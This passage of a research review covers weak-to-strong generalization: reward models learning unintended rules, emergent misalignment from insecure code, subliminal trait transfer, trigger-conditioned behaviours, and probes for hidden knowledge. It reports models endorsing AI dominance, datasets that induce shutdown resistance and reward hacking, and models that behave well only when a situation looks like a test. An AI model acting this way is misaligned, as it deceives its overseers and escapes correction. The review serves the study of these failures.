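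A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on Python programming problems chose the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time. A model trained on easy pattern puzzles was right on 75% of much harder ones. If the researchers had run only these tests, they could have concluded that the model had learned the concept of following instructions.

But in most of these tests, the reply that obeys the instruction is also the one a knowledgeable, helpful person would write. Clymer and colleagues therefore built test sets in which the two replies differ. The last column below shows how well the same model did after training on examples of the test cases or close substitutes for them.

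| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy after training on such cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern puzzles | Requests designed to invite sycophancy | 94% | 97% |
| Python problems | Questions about common misconceptions | 59% | 94% |
| Mathematics | Instructions with a reward on offer for disobeying them | 46% | 92% |
| Python problems | Instructions to give a wrong answer | 42% | 95% |
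| Pattern puzzles | Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13% | 100% |
| American history | Instructions to be unhelpful | 12% | 100% |

An accuracy of 12% is much worse than guessing, so the model consistently favored the wrong reply. It was trained on correct labels, so it can't have copied this from a teacher's mistakes and must have learned what this report calls a third rule.

That rule seems to be related to how likely a reply is as ordinary text. Clymer and colleagues compared their trained models with an untrained policy that always picks the reply to which the language model gives a higher probability. The trained 30-billion-parameter model agreed with this policy on 70% of the test cases, but chose the reply that followed the instruction on only 66%.

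There is only weak evidence for the simplest explanation, that the training labels themselves rewarded predictable text. The better reply was often also the more predictable one, but how often this was true of the training data only weakly predicted how many mistakes the trained model shared with the untrained policy. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that models more readily learn features that are common in their pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable character, though they describe their evidence as weak. If they are right, pretraining can lead a model to learn the wrong concept as well as the right one.

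Larger models did better when the subject changed, but on average they did no better on tests where following instructions and following a similar rule call for different answers. Their mistakes also overlapped *more* with those of the untrained policy. The models ranged from 3 to 30 billion parameters, all small by current standards, so the trend may not continue. Still, the results show that better scores on ordinary new subjects can hide a lack of progress on tests where the rules conflict.

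### Can a different training method fix this?

Clymer and colleagues chose 15 of the hardest shifts as a benchmark and compared several training methods on them. They measured each method's improvement over the untrained policy as a share of the accuracy the model could reach after training on the test cases. The maximum possible improvement was about 48%. Standard fine-tuning achieved 4%, and the best method achieved 12%. The best method takes the average difference between the model's activations on good and bad replies, much like the concept vectors described earlier, and uses that direction to judge new replies. Its accuracy was close to guessing or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts.

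On familiar cases, the fine-tuned models were right 94% of the time, and the method that generalized best was right 86% of the time. A developer who chose between them by these scores would have picked the fine-tuned models, which generalized worse.

In one of the shifts, the better reply was always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test. The best method improved on the untrained policy by 63%, but choosing at random improved on it by 52%, because the untrained policy was wrong nearly every time. Fine-tuning gave no improvement, so the fine-tuned model must also have chosen the shorter, worse reply in nearly every case.

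Adding a few correct examples of the new situation to the training data can help. On one sycophancy test, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with examples from the test set greatly raised accuracy. But a model that had learned a wrong rule about reply length kept using it even when 10% of its training examples contradicted it. Its training loss was almost zero, perhaps because it had memorised the exceptions. In both cases, the developers had to know what kind of new situation to expect and what the right answers were.

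### Where the teacher has no knowledge

There can also be whole areas that a weak teacher is unable to judge. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) examines whether a strong student might behave well in areas its teacher knows and worse in areas the teacher doesn't. The paper's term for this is weak-to-strong deception. The student and teacher follow the original OpenAI setting, so the shift studied is mainly from areas the teacher knows to areas it doesn't, rather than from one dataset to another.

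Like the elicitation view, the paper holds that weak labels can bring out good behaviour even in areas where the teacher knows nothing. Its example is amphetamine, which the student may know about and the teacher may not. The concern is that the student might behave well only in areas the teacher knows about.

A student could plausibly learn to be safe only where its teacher can recognise danger, without any intention to deceive. Suppose training also rewards the student for being as helpful as possible, and this sometimes conflicts with safety. The teacher marks unsafe help as wrong in areas it understands, which lowers the student's reward, but it may approve the same kind of help elsewhere. A student that can tell these areas apart then earns the most reward by being safe only in the areas the teacher understands. From outside, it would look much like a model that researchers had trained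 to misbehave on a cue.

A student trained on a weak teacher's labels may be less accurate outside the teacher's knowledge just because those cases are harder. Suppose the student is right on 88% of the cases its teacher knows and 60% of the others. If the same model trained on correct labels scores 90% and 62%, the weak labels lower accuracy by 2 points on both groups, and the unfamiliar cases are simply harder. If the correctly trained model scores 90% and 85%, the weak labels lower accuracy by 2 points on the familiar cases and 25 on the unfamiliar ones. Only the latter result would suggest that the student's behaviour depends on what the teacher can judge.

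Even then, the student might not be exploiting the boundary. Its teacher's labels in the second area may be so poor that any student would learn less from them, as with AlexNet and the noisy pictures.

### Small teachers in 2026

More recent experiments use reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started with a seven-billion-parameter student that solved 56.7% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that solved 51.3%. The student wrote its own solutions and learned to match the teacher's probabilities at each step. Its score dropped to about 50%, close to the teacher's.

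This is a clear case of a student that becomes worse by imitating its teacher. Feng and colleagues avoided it by using two versions of the teacher, one from before and one from after it had learned to solve problems by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards correct answers. The student learned from how the teacher had *changed*. In simplified form,

new probability ∝ student's probability × (teacher's after / teacher's before)

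where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the student must choose between steps A and B and gives A a probability of 70%. The teacher gave A 20% before its training and gives it 40% now. A student that imitates the teacher would move from 70% down to 40%. With the new rule, A gets 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and B gets 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225, so the student's probability for A rises to 86%. The teacher still prefers B, but the student learns only that correct answers made the teacher prefer B less than before.

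With this method, the student's score rose from 56.7% to 63.1%. A four-billion-parameter student that started at 72.5%, far above the teacher, rose to 77.6%. The division cancels errors that the teacher had before its training and still has, which ordinary labels can't do. But the method needs a teacher whose training relied on checkable answers, and the tests covered only competition mathematics.

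*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested a larger student that had learned mathematics from a small expert on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and on following detailed instructions (IFBench). This is student-side shift with a real model as the teacher.

| | Science questions | Instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small expert | 51.8 | 26.0 |
| Student before training | 38.9 | 26.3 |
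| Student that imitated the expert | 54.4 | 25.9 |
| Student trained with the paper's own method | 56.5 | 27.0 |

On the science questions, the student that imitated the expert gained 15.5 points and did better than the expert. So training on a small model's mathematics can improve a larger model's work on another subject. But the expert, though smaller, was already much better at science than the untrained student, so it was not a weaker teacher on that test. On the instructions, imitation left the student slightly worse than before. According to the paper, this suggests that the student absorbed the expert's limitations, but the drop was only 0.4 points and could easily be noise.

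*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) varied the difference in size between teacher and student and the kind of test text. The teachers helped pretrain the students, which each learned from 50 billion tokens. Teachers smaller than their students improved the students' predictions on unfamiliar text and their accuracy on later tasks. On familiar text, however, every smaller teacher worsened the predictions of the largest student, which had eight billion parameters.

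Developers worry about the reverse effect, in which a student looks fine on familiar cases and fails on new ones. The small teacher's smoother predictions may have kept the student from fitting its training text too closely. These students were learning to predict text in general rather than to apply a single concept, so the result can't show whether a label such as "safe" would keep its meaning in unfamiliar situations. But it is another reason not to judge behaviour in those situations by scores in familiar ones.

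### The combination that these experiments leave out

The evidence best supports the elicitation view when the new cases are harder or come from another subject, and when the labels are correct. The second view gets some support from the students that stayed near AlexNet's accuracy and from the seven-billion-parameter student that dropped to its teacher's level. Both results come from testing students on the same kind of task they had trained on.

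The tests of reward models mainly show drift through a third rule. After training on the test cases, the same models were usually more than 90% accurate, so the tests don't show that the models lacked the intended concept. Clymer and colleagues caution, however, that this training might have taught the models something new. None of the experiments tests the claim that some cases have no settled answer, because each experiment needed an answer key.

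A strong AI model with a much weaker supervisor would face three conditions at once: a large gap in ability, systematic errors by the supervisor, and new situations that the supervisor never labelled.

| Experiment | Large gap in ability | Pattern in the label errors | Student-side shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet and damaged pictures | Yes | Probably | No |
| Easy to hard questions | No weak teacher | No | Yes |
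| Reward models on other instructions | No weak teacher | No | Yes |
| Small mathematics expert, science test | No, the expert was better at science | Unknown | Yes |
| Keyword labels for film reviews | Yes | Yes | Slight |

The experiment by Lang and colleagues described earlier, shown in the last row, comes closest to combining all three. The student did much better than chance on reviews that its teacher could not label. But these were still ordinary film reviews, and training adjusted only a linear layer.

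Adding up the results of separate experiments can give a wrong estimate of the combined effect of all three conditions. In the earlier example with the feature u and the cue v, a student that learns v from its teacher loses only 5 points of accuracy on familiar cases, and a student that learns u from correct labels loses nothing when the situations change. These losses add up to 5 points, but a student that learns v from its teacher loses 50 points in the new situations.

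## What a student learns beyond the decisions it was shown

Even when trained on correct labels, the reward models that Clymer and colleagues tested learned a rule that was neither the intended concept nor a teacher's rule. Those models only judged replies, but in other experiments a rule of this kind determined how an agent acted, or changed a model's behaviour on subjects that its training data never mentioned.

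### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

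*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a different problem, because its skills have failed.

"Collect the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Even after the coin moved, it was unclear whether the agent was simply going right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. Further experiments showed that "go right" was the better description.

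As with the reward models, wrong feedback can't explain the rule. But the agent learned only by playing, whereas a pretrained model might know from text that players usually want coins. CoinRun therefore shows that correct feedback can produce a skilful agent with a third rule, but it doesn't show how often this would happen to a student that already has the intended concept.

### From insecure code to general misbehaviour

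In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned aligned language models on code with security flaws and found that the models also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. Such a model could endorse AI dominance, extremist politics and misogyny, as Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*.

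*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the training. Deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, and misalignment rose by 19.5 points on TruthfulQA and 13.4 points on the paper's own benchmark. But the paper also cites an earlier study that found no such effect in Qwen3-32B.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which they gave the insecure code an educational context. The resulting models did not become broadly misaligned, though according to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) they still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without that context. But when a system prompt mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class, a small share of their answers were misaligned. The educational context seems to have confined the broad misalignment to similar conversations rather than prevented it.

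A weak teacher that approves a flawed program has usually missed the flaw. If a stronger student can see the flaw, several rules would explain the approval: this kind of flaw doesn't matter, flaws in general don't matter, or users should get harmful code. The insecure-code experiments can't show which rule a student would learn from an honest teacher's mistakes, because researchers chose the code for its flaws and no weaker model judged it.

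### Harmless data with side effects

Even harmless training data can have a broad effect. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training on outdated bird names could make a model respond as if it lived in the 19th century. They called such effects *weird generalization*. Every example fit both "use old bird names" and "behave as if it were the 19th century", and the model adopted the broader rule.

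Researchers had found only a few dozen datasets of this kind, so *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) automated the search. The program generated sets of about 150 questions and answers, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on each set, and checked whether the fine-tuned model showed a chosen behaviour more often than the original. Other models judged whether the data looked ordinary and whether a reader could predict the effect.

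The search produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. In 63% of trials, machine learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets correctly named a behaviour that the data induced, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

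Of the datasets, 72% had the same effect on five other models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, so the effects depend largely on the data and not on quirks of one model. But Ye and colleagues selected the datasets for their side effects, so the total doesn't show how common such effects are in ordinary data. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. Anthropic also ran into the problem by accident when it found that a business-skills dataset had made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

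One explanation is that training changes which character, or persona, a model plays. A model trained on insecure code can fit it by becoming more like an assistant that doesn't mind harming its users, and this affects its other conversations too. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested a related prediction. Its experiments used a prefix to put a model in a persona, such as a competitor, then trained the model to continue web text under that prefix as it would by default. The effects of later training under the same prefix spread much more widely. For reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), a measure of the effect's narrowness fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. If this explanation is right, labels may affect the student most broadly when it learns them in its ordinary character.

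### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through text unrelated to the trait. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard answers that contain anything other than numbers. When they then fine-tune a student on the remaining lists and ask for its favourite animal, it often names cats.

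Strictly, this is mimicry, because the student answers as its teacher would, even though the question wasn't in the training data. But the trait the student learns can differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also acquired preferences for similar animals, cities or colours, and that these often grew more than the preference the teacher had.

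Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model. To see why, suppose one internal setting makes a model like owls more and write the number 7 more often. Training a copy of the model to like owls turns the setting up, so the copy writes more 7s. A student from the same base can match those 7s by turning up the same setting, which also makes it like owls. In another model, the setting that produces more 7s may have nothing to do with owls.

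The general argument has the same form. Let θ₀ be the parameters that both models start from, and let the teacher's training change them by a small amount δ. The teacher's outputs on the unrelated text then change by about Jδ, where J records how each output depends on each parameter. If the student takes one training step of size η towards those outputs, its parameters change by ηJᵀJδ, and

δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|² ≥ 0

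So the step can't move the student against its teacher's change, and it moves the student partly in the same direction whenever Jδ isn't zero. If the models start from different parameters, the student has a different J and the product can be negative. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds only near the shared starting point and doesn't cover a whole training run.

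The argument explains why a shared start helps, but doesn't prove that transfer requires one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weaker transfer without it. They trained students on number lists from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and compared each student with controls whose teachers had no such preference. These are their results for the Pythia models, with OLMo as the other architecture in the last row:

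| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student gives to the teacher's animal.

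Shared origin mattered less in on-policy training, where the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next token. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A teacher with 160 million parameters passed it to every larger Pythia model tested, up to 2.8 billion parameters, which is the direction that matters for weak teaching. But in a variant of this experiment with a student of 410 million parameters, almost none of the preference passed when the researchers excluded animal names from the loss. So the small teacher influenced the larger student mainly through the probabilities it gave to animal names, not through a hidden signal in unrelated words.

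More complex traits can pass between models with the same base. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A Qwen teacher had no such effect on a Nemotron model, which scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. After training on the teacher's probabilities for number lists, students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a female name, and never when the name was male or absent. A student can therefore learn a behaviour along with the condition that triggers it, and tests that don't meet the condition would miss the behaviour.

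A weak teacher and a strong student of different sizes can't start from the same parameters, so sampled text should usually transfer little of the teacher's character. Yes-or-no verdicts probably also transfer less of it than long answers do. The risk of transfer is greater if developers make the teacher from a copy of the student, or if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token. These conclusions are tentative, because Tang and colleagues mostly tested small models and preferences for animals. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in Qwen and Gemma models. It often disappeared when they changed the system prompt or trained all of the model's parameters instead of a small add-on. But Tang and colleagues found it after training all the parameters of a small Pythia model.

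### What the teacher contributes and what the data contribute

Askin and colleagues separated the teacher's influence from the training text's. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing) and made a teacher misaligned by training it on bad answers for one combination. A student that started from the same aligned model then learned from this teacher on harmless prompts.

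With Llama-3.1-8B, the original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time and the misaligned teachers did so 83.3% of the time. Students reached 57.6% to 71.5%, depending on the training method. Students trained on mathematics prompts reached only 24.5% to 31.8%, although they had more than six times as many examples. The training data therefore strongly affected how much misalignment passed to the student.

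To find out what determined where the misalignment appeared, the researchers had one model write the answers and another supply the probabilities that the student, Qwen3-14B, learned to match. They made each model misaligned on either medical tutoring or sports summaries. The last three columns show how often the student gave misaligned answers to each kind of request.

| Teacher misaligned on | Writer misaligned on | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Finance tutoring |
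| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 42.8% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 5.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 10.5% |

The whole pattern changed with the teacher but very little with the writer, so developers would have learned little about where the student would misbehave by inspecting the training text. Misalignment also spread more easily to the same task on another topic than to a different task, so a student may carry a disposition from medicine to finance more readily than from tutoring to summarizing.

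The teachers in this study were as capable as their students, and the researchers had made them misaligned on purpose. A weak but well-meaning teacher would have a different influence, because its mistakes would come from its limited ability.

### Can a broad disposition keep the meaning?

Good behaviour spread in the same way. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned models on good answers, answers from almost any single combination of topic and task brought misalignment close to zero across a broad set of prompts. Aligned teachers also restored good behaviour through general prompts not specifically about safety.

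A weak teacher's verdicts on simple programs could strengthen a student's general disposition to protect users, which the student would then apply to programs the teacher can't judge. But systematic mistakes in those verdicts could weaken the disposition just as broadly. The results somewhat favour the more optimistic possibility, since good behaviour returned almost completely while misalignment passed only partly from teacher to student. However, the difference may be due to the extensive safety training the models had before the researchers made them misaligned. The good examples may only have brought back an earlier disposition, much as the elicitation view would predict.

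A disposition is also less precise than a concept. A student that generally acts to protect users can still misjudge which programs endanger them, especially if its teacher always approved one dangerous kind of program. Broad generalization could therefore prevent general malice without correcting the teacher's error.

### Broader training and the problem of recognisable tests

Developers can make some third rules less likely by training on more varied situations. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed coins throughout the last fifth of each level, and the agent learned to collect them anywhere. Mazes needed more variety, since an agent that had to find cheese near the top right corner kept relying on location until the cheese appeared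 over a fairly large area.

One proposal is to train language models on high-stakes decisions, such as whether to evade human control, as well as on chat and small tasks. Developers would also vary details that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the setting and wording.

Adding new situations to training works only if someone can label them correctly. In CoinRun, the reward was still correct when the coin was moved. But if a weak teacher judges programs by a list of dangerous functions, it will label dangerous programs that call none of them as safe, and adding those programs gives the student more evidence for the wrong rule. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned the right goal after further training on new levels that had no reward information. The agent could learn from such levels that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but not which one the developers want,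 so its preference for the coin had to come from somewhere else.

Developers who had a process that reliably found the right action in unfamiliar situations could also use it directly. Training a student on the process's decisions might still be worthwhile, because the student would cost less to run and might follow trained behaviour more reliably than it would follow a prompt.

Another objection is that invented scenarios about escaping control or seizing power rarely look like ordinary work. A model could fit every label by learning only to behave well when a situation looks like a test. Critics suspect that similar training made Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at noticing evaluations. More realistic scenarios would make this rule harder to learn, but a stronger model may be better at spotting what is artificial about them. The rule would do little harm if the model mistook every important real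 decision for a test, but developers can't rely on that.

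## Which tests would tell kept meaning from drift

A developer who has trained a student on a weak teacher's labels needs to know which rule the student learned before relying on it in unfamiliar situations. Accuracy and PGR can't show this, because very different students can get the same score. Suppose the teacher is right in half of the new cases and a student trained on true labels is right in all of them. Each of the three students below is right in 75% of the cases, which gives a PGR of 0.5.

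| How the student decides | Right where the teacher is right | Right where the teacher is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the concept in half of the cases the teacher gets wrong, and otherwise as the teacher would | 100% | 50% |
| By a cue unrelated to the teacher's mistakes | 75% | 75% |
| By a rule that corrects all of the teacher's mistakes but fails in half of the other cases | 50% | 100% |

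Knowing how accurate both models were before training doesn't help much in predicting how well the student will do afterward. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that learns from a teacher with 70% and reaches 75%, which is puzzling unless the two models have different knowledge. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the teachers have the same squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error depends on whether the student can represent the largest part of the teachers' error.

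*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a PGR of up to 100% for some models on mathematics benchmarks. A student with that score can't be an exact copy of its teacher, but it may not have kept the teacher's meaning either, because a different rule that happens to work on those benchmarks would score just as well.

### Scoring disagreement cases

A more informative test scores unfamiliar cases where the teacher's rule is wrong separately from those where it is right. For the teacher that calls a program unsafe only if it contains a listed function, researchers could write 200 unfamiliar programs on which this rule is wrong and 200 on which it is right. The first set would include dangerous programs with no listed function and harmless programs that contain one.

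Suppose the student's answer matches the intended concept in 150 of the 200 cases where the concept and the teacher disagree, or 75% (95% confidence interval about 69 to 81%), and matches the teacher's answer in the other 50. On the 200 programs where the concept and the teacher agree, the student gives a different answer in 40, or 20%. Neither the concept nor the teacher's rule can produce those 40 answers, so they suggest a third rule.

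The 40 departures also affect how we should interpret the 50 answers that match the teacher's. When the only answers are "safe" and "unsafe", a student that follows a third rule will still match either the concept or the teacher by chance in every disagreement case. Suppose the student uses this rule equally often whether the concept and teacher agree or disagree, and the rule matches the concept half the time. To produce 20% errors where they agree, the student must use the rule in 40% of cases. In the disagreement cases, the rule then accounts for 20 percentage points of the student's agreement with the concept and 20 points of its agreement with the teacher. That leaves 55% for the concept and 5% for mimicry, compared with the 25% mimicry suggested by a simple count.

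The departures could also be ordinary mistakes on difficult programs. To check this, researchers can give the same programs to a copy of the student trained on true labels. If the copy makes most of the same mistakes, difficulty is the likelier explanation. Researchers should also test the student before fine-tuning, so that they don't count errors it already shared with its teacher as learned from the teacher.

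Only cases where the concept and the teacher's rule disagree are informative, and random tests contain few of them. If the two disagree in 5% of cases, a random test of 1,000 holds only about 50 disagreements, and the interval around 75% widens to roughly 63 to 87%. Finding 200 disagreements this way would take about 4,000 correctly labelled programs. Constructing disagreement cases takes less work, but 200 variants of one flaw provide little more evidence than a single example, so the set needs many kinds of flaw. Even then, the 75% applies only to the mix of flaws the researchers thought of.

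### Experts who grade what the teacher could not

Someone has to know the right answer in a disagreement case. In *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, experts know the answer and grade the result. The model is less capable than these experts but more capable than the non-experts who supervise it.

In the first experiment, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people talked to a language model for help answering two sets of hard questions. The method was imperfect but produced surprisingly good labels. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which more elaborate assistance gave human judges no overall advantage over plain conversation with a model. Experts found many of the AI-written research guidelines in the second study unhelpful, so poor assistance may be part of the reason.

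*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software development. A user who can't fully specify or check what they want steers a strong model, and an expert who took no part in the work grades how well the final document matches the user's intent. The aim is for non-expert supervision to produce results close to those of expert supervision.

These studies look for better ways to supervise. To test whether a label keeps its meaning, researchers would instead train a model on the non-experts' unaltered labels and have experts grade its decisions in situations the non-experts never labelled. For example, nursing students could label ordinary prescriptions as safe or unsafe, and pharmacists could then grade the model on rare combinations of drugs. If the model approves the dangerous combinations that the nursing students would have approved, it is mimicking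 them. If it agrees with the pharmacists, it may have kept the meaning, but sandwiching can't rule out that it is simulating a better-informed human.

### One teacher and a series of stronger students

If the argument about human simulators is right, students start to mimic their teacher above some unknown level of capability. Testing one student can't reveal this change, but researchers could train a series of increasingly capable students on the same teacher's labels and give them all the same disagreement cases. They would have to keep the number of labels and the length of training constant, since both can affect how many of the teacher's errors a student learns.

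So far, the trend mostly matches what the elicitation view predicts. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors in OpenAI's experiments, and they recovered a larger share of the performance gap on average in Jeon and colleagues' experiments. But the trend might reverse in students larger than those tested, so these results can't guarantee that the next model will do as well.

*Trust Functions* (2026) instead bootstraps through a chain of students, keeping only the labels that seem trustworthy. The gains accumulate along the chain, but according to the paper, errors in weak labels often grow when situations change. A chain is also a poor test for a turning point, because each step changes the teacher and keeps the gap in ability between teacher and student small.

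If each student gets its own 200 disagreement cases, a drop in the curve from 84% to 78% could be due to chance. Using the same cases for every student makes the comparison more precise, because researchers can count how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many changed from wrong to right.

### Probes and contrast-consistent search

A behavioural test shows what a student decides, but a student that decides wrongly may still represent the right answer. Researchers can use probes to look for that answer in the student's activations. However, a probe trained on the teacher's labels may also learn the teacher's mistakes.

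*Contrast-consistent search* avoids this by using no labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, one that ends with "Yes" and one that ends with "No". They recorded the model's activations on both and subtracted each group's average, to remove the effect of the final word itself. They then trained a probe to give each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, with the lowest average of

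loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is zero when either probability is zero, so the probe can't do well by answering 50% every time. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the researchers used the right answers to settle that.

Averaged over five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on true labels. More relevant here, when one model, UnifiedQA, was given a prompt that began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly from 82.1% to 83.8%. A probe like this might reveal when a student model copies its teacher's errors but still represents the correct answer internally.

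*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss can't single out the truth. Take any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question mentions a cat, and let h be 1 for yes and 0 for no. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, both terms of the loss are zero, the best possible score. Something other than the loss therefore determines which feature the method finds, usually how prominent each feature is in the activations.

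Farquhar and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, many of the probes learned to detect the added word, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A strong student may represent its teacher's verdict as prominently as the model represented Alice's opinion. The researchers expect later methods to have the same problem, because strong models will represent what many different people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. They also admit that the Alice probes may have detected only whether the two mentions of "positive" or "negative" in the text matched.

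Later results are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes can generalize reasonably well with limited supervision. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that none of the several methods they tried was reliable on harder datasets. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. Changing the tense of one solution usually lowered accuracy by no more than 2 points, which fits the idea that the methods find whatever is most prominent.

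Canavan and colleagues also tested whether the methods could tell harmless computer commands from malicious ones. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmless example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen malicious one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, as is likely in practice, only one method scored above 0.75, a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. The larger model may represent truth in a similar way for arithmetic and for computer security, which would support the elicitation view. But without labelled malicious commands, a developer could not have known which model's probe to trust.

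### Models that err on cue

To test whether a probe can recover knowledge that a model doesn't express, researchers need a model that has the right answer but gives a wrong one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), using eight base models and 12 datasets. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". In the addition dataset, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 53 + 24 = 77 and accepts 53 + 24 = 87.

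The researchers trained probes only on questions with Alice in the prompt, then applied them to questions with Bob in it. Their main comparison scored only questions on which Alice and Bob disagree. On these questions, a probe has an AUROC of 1 if it fully tracks Alice's answers and 0 if it fully tracks Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts.

A second test is closer to the situation of a developer who can check only easy cases. The probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels and 0.87 for one trained and tested on Alice's correct ones. It recovered 75% of the gap between those two, and probes generally recovered more of the gap in more capable models.

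Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while some on later layers switched to predicting the model's output. Contrast-consistent search rarely made this switch, but it was less accurate overall. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when trained on all questions, including those that nobody could have labelled, so it gained nothing from not needing labels.

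Mallen and colleagues also trained a detector on the pattern of probe outputs across all layers for Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. A developer might use such a detector to notice that a student reaches its verdicts differently in new situations, even without knowing if the verdicts are wrong.

The quirky models learned Alice's correct answers in the same training that taught them Bob's errors, while a weak teacher's student sees only flawed labels. The results therefore show that probes can often find knowledge that a model has but doesn't express, but they don't show whether a weak teacher's student has such knowledge.

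*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) came somewhat closer to this problem. The researchers trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its training data nor its prompt, so the model had to work out the word. They then recovered the word by looking inside the model with two tools. The *logit lens* converts activations partway through the network into words, as if they came from its last layer. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. But methods that used only the model's outputs also worked, so the experiment doesn't show that looking inside was necessary. A single secret word is also much easier to recognise than the boundary of a concept such as "safe".

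### Changing the student from inside
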